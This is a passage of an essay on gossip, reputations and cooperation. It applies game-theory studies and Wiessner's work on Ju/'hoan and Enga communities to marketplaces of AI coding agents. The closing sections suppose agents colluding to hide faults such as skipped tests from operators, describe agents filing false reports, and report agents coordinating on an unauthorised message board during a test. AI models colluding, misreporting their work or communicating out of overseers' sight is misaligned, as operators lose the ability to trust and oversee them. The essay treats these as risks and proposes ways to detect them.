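or 3.9%. If the observers disagree about the recipient, they will reach opposite verdicts on the donor, unless exactly one of them misreads the act. Let d be the share of agents they disagree about. Once they have judged everyone again, it becomes

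d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e

Observers who start in complete agreement disagree about 28% of agents after ten rounds and 46% after thirty. The limit is 50%, the rate expected if they judged at random. Disagreement spreads more slowly under Simple Standing because observers approve of every donation, so their views of the recipient matter only when the donor refuses.

More gossip can repair this failure. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculate how much gossip a group needs to restore agreement, whether members talk to one another or listen to a single source. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) reaches the same threshold with a more general theory. Gossip moves a group from entirely private opinions towards a single shared opinion, which it reaches when gossip is unlimited. Earlier simulations by Hilbe's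 team suggested that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation (*Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction*, 2018).

Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) propose another remedy, graded scores, in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. One misread act might lower an agent's score from 5 to 4, and most listeners will still deal with the agent. If the only ratings were "good" and "bad", the same error could make all of them refuse to.

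In Wu's Harvest game, agents collected the most apples when they shared opinions with the whole group, but the apples were less equally divided. Agents averaged more than 110 apples each in every version with reputations, compared with about 50 without. They could temporarily remove one another from play, and they targeted agents with bad reputations most accurately when opinions reached everyone. Wu suggests that inequality rose because an agent with a bad reputation became a target for the whole group and couldn't recover. When agents shared opinions only with others nearby, they kept most of the gain without the extra inequality.

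Gossip can also lead everyone to agree on something false. Boyd and Mathew (2021) argue that people often misjudge whether a partner has cooperated, because they don't know what the partner expected or how much of a burden helping would have been. According to ASU News' *Reciprocal cooperation is not just a game* (2021), their explanation is that people cope by having outsiders settle disagreements about what happened. A platform could do this by publishing one verdict, with the evidence, whenever two customers judge the same refusal differently. It should suspect private disagreement if customers increasingly contradict one another about an agent whose results in random checks haven't changed.

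### What happens to a message after five steps

A customer's agent may hear about a coding agent from someone who heard it from someone else. Suppose the message is simply yes or no, and each agent that passes it on reverses it by mistake with probability e. After n steps, the chance that it is right is

(1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2

| Steps | 10% error per step | 2% error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% |
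| 5 | 66% | 91% |
| 10 | 55% | 83% |

With a 10% error rate per step, 59% of messages get through five steps without an error. Some of the others still arrive correct, but only because two errors cancelled out.

Hearing a message through several routes improves accuracy only modestly. If three separate five-step chains each have a 66% chance of being right, the majority is right 74% of the time. The improvement is even smaller if all three chains start with the same agent's mistake.

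People rely less on gossip when they know it may contain accidental errors. In an experiment reported in *Will any gossip do?* (Fonseca and Peters, 2018), gossip did less for cooperation when players knew that a message had a high chance of describing the wrong person. The experiment found no such effect from lies that players chose to tell. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) cites two simulation studies in which players tended to ignore unreliable information from others. Ignoring such information protects listeners from false warnings, but it also keeps true warnings from deterring anyone.

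The best way to prevent distortion is to avoid retelling. An agent that passes on a warning should include the job number and a link to the first witness's signed message, so that every listener can check the original directly. The platform can measure distortion by comparing later versions with the original. It should look especially for lost qualifications, such as "failed one test of 40" becoming "failed its tests".

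### When the community outgrows gossip

Gossip becomes less effective as a group grows because a witness can reach only so many others. In the earlier example, a liar gains 10 from a false claim, and a caught liar loses 38 in future business if every partner hears. Suppose a victim tells 50 others. In a community of 150, about the number of people Lee knew at the waterhole, a third of future partners hear, and a platform needs to check at least 44% of claims to make lying unprofitable. Among 10,000 possible partners, only 0.5% hear, and the platform needs to check at least 98%.

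Choosing partners can partly offset the difficulty of sustaining cooperation in large groups. In *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* (2016), simulated agents that gossiped and chose their partners established cooperation even in large groups. Without gossip or choice of partners, cooperation declined as groups grew. But the model left out deliberately false gossip, which is harder to recognise among strangers. A searchable record gives agents on a large platform some of the same advantages, because a buyer can look up a coding agent without knowing any of its earlier customers.

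Wiessner explains that when arguments in forager camps become too bitter, people leave, then come together again once tempers have cooled. This separates enemies before they do serious harm, but people who never come back also escape their reputations. The Ju/'hoansi have since largely settled in villages, where moving away is harder.

According to Peaceful Societies, a website that summarises Wiessner's study of Ju/'hoan conversations, she concluded that rapid social change and alcohol had also weakened verbal criticism so much that people could no longer control offenders. She suggested that councils of leaders with government support might have to take over. Homicides rose sharply between 1993 and 2003, but alcohol can cause violence even where gossip works well, so the rise doesn't show how much of the problem came from settlement.

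The Enga partly solve this with 153 village courts, each serving 600 to 2,500 people. Five or more magistrates, usually respected local leaders, sit outdoors two afternoons a week while 30 to more than 200 people watch. They hear all sides, and anyone present can offer evidence or an opinion. A case takes one to three hours. University of Utah's *Restorative justice preferred among the Enga* quotes senior magistrate Anton Yongapen as saying that the courts have no law books and that the community must see justice done.

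Wiessner's team observed 333 cases in three of these courts between 2008 and 2019. The evidence was conflicting or inconclusive in 12% of the 311 cases she analysed, and both sides were satisfied with the decision in 56%. One side was unhappy in about a third, usually over the amount of compensation. The magistrates never called the police or recommended jail.

The community then adjusted the payments. In 27 of the 42 cases the researchers followed up, the wrongdoer's side paid more than the court had ordered, often with help from relatives and neighbours. In three cases nobody helped, because the person was stingy, uncooperative or a repeat offender. Reputation therefore still affected the outcome, but only after a public hearing had established what the person had done.

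Like an Enga court, a platform's dispute panel could hear both agents and any witnesses. But if each case took two hours, as it does there, 10,000 disputes a month would need 20,000 hours of hearings. Wiessner also warns that this kind of justice is hard to expand without formal leadership and doesn't remove dangerous people. The platform would have to settle most cases automatically and reserve hearings for the few where the evidence is unclear. A community is too large to rely on gossip if most buyers can't find reliable information about the agents they are about to hire.

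### When exclusion is no threat

An agent has no future business to protect if its operator is about to retire it or plans to bring it back under a new name. Even if all customers warn each other, the warnings come too late to affect an agent that has already left with its last fees. An operator that suddenly accepts many large jobs or asks for its deposit back may be preparing to leave. The platform can hold fees until it has checked the work, and keep the deposit for some time after the last job.

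Some agents are so useful that customers keep hiring them even after hearing that their reports are sometimes false. Suppose each repair by a coding agent is worth 100 to a retailer, and each repair by the next best agent is worth 60. If 8% of the first agent's reports are false and each false report costs the retailer 200, the average loss is 16 per job. The retailer still gains 24 more per job by hiring the dishonest agent.

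If all customers hear about the agent's lies but only a tenth stop hiring it, its loss in the earlier example falls from 38 to 3.8. The minimum check rate then rises from 21% to 72%. More gossip won't lower that rate, because the customers already know about the lies.

People make similar allowances for valuable members of their community. Wiessner found that Enga known for substance abuse or a hot temper still received ample help with compensation payments if they were generous and cooperative in community affairs. This keeps them in the community, but it can leave them with little reason to change.

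A designer can tell that gossip is failing to discipline an agent when complaints against it increase but its sales don't fall. Excluding the agent might harm its customers more than its operator. The platform could instead fine the operator for each false claim, require checks of all the agent's work at the operator's expense, or help competing agents improve. The platform needs authority over the operator to do this, and an operator that dominates the market could threaten to leave. In that case, customers may need a contract that a court can enforce.

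### When agents enforce the wrong rule

Gossip rewards whatever the group approves of, which may not be honesty. Zhu and colleagues point out that universal refusal is still stable in a donation game with public gossip. If everyone else refuses regardless of what they hear, no single donor gains by giving. In Wu's games, the designer decided which acts improved an agent's reputation. If the rules had rewarded picking the last apple, the agents would probably have learned to strip the orchard through the same process.

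Human communities have enforced harmful rules too. Enga men once had to help defend their clan, and fights with neighbouring clans were frequent. After fighters adopted guns and wars became more destructive, many men began refusing to fight. Wiessner reports that people are gradually accepting this. The change would not have happened if the community had successfully punished every refusal.

AI agents could also use gossip to enforce a harmful norm, such as hiding faults from operators. Coding agents might recommend colleagues that never report a skipped test and avoid those that do. Each agent would then have a reason to lie to its operator, and that reason would grow stronger as the gossip spread.

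Agents can also coordinate where their operators aren't looking. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in a security test had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, although the test was supposed to keep them apart. Designers therefore can't assume that the official channel contains everything agents tell one another, though the finding doesn't show that these agents used reputations to enforce a norm.

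The clearest signs of a bad norm are that agents with excellent reputations do badly in random checks, or that an agent's reputation falls after it admits a fault. To detect these signs, the platform has to choose and check jobs without relying on the agents' opinions. People outside the group should also define misconduct, read a sample of the messages, and give agents a way to report faults without other agents seeing the reports.
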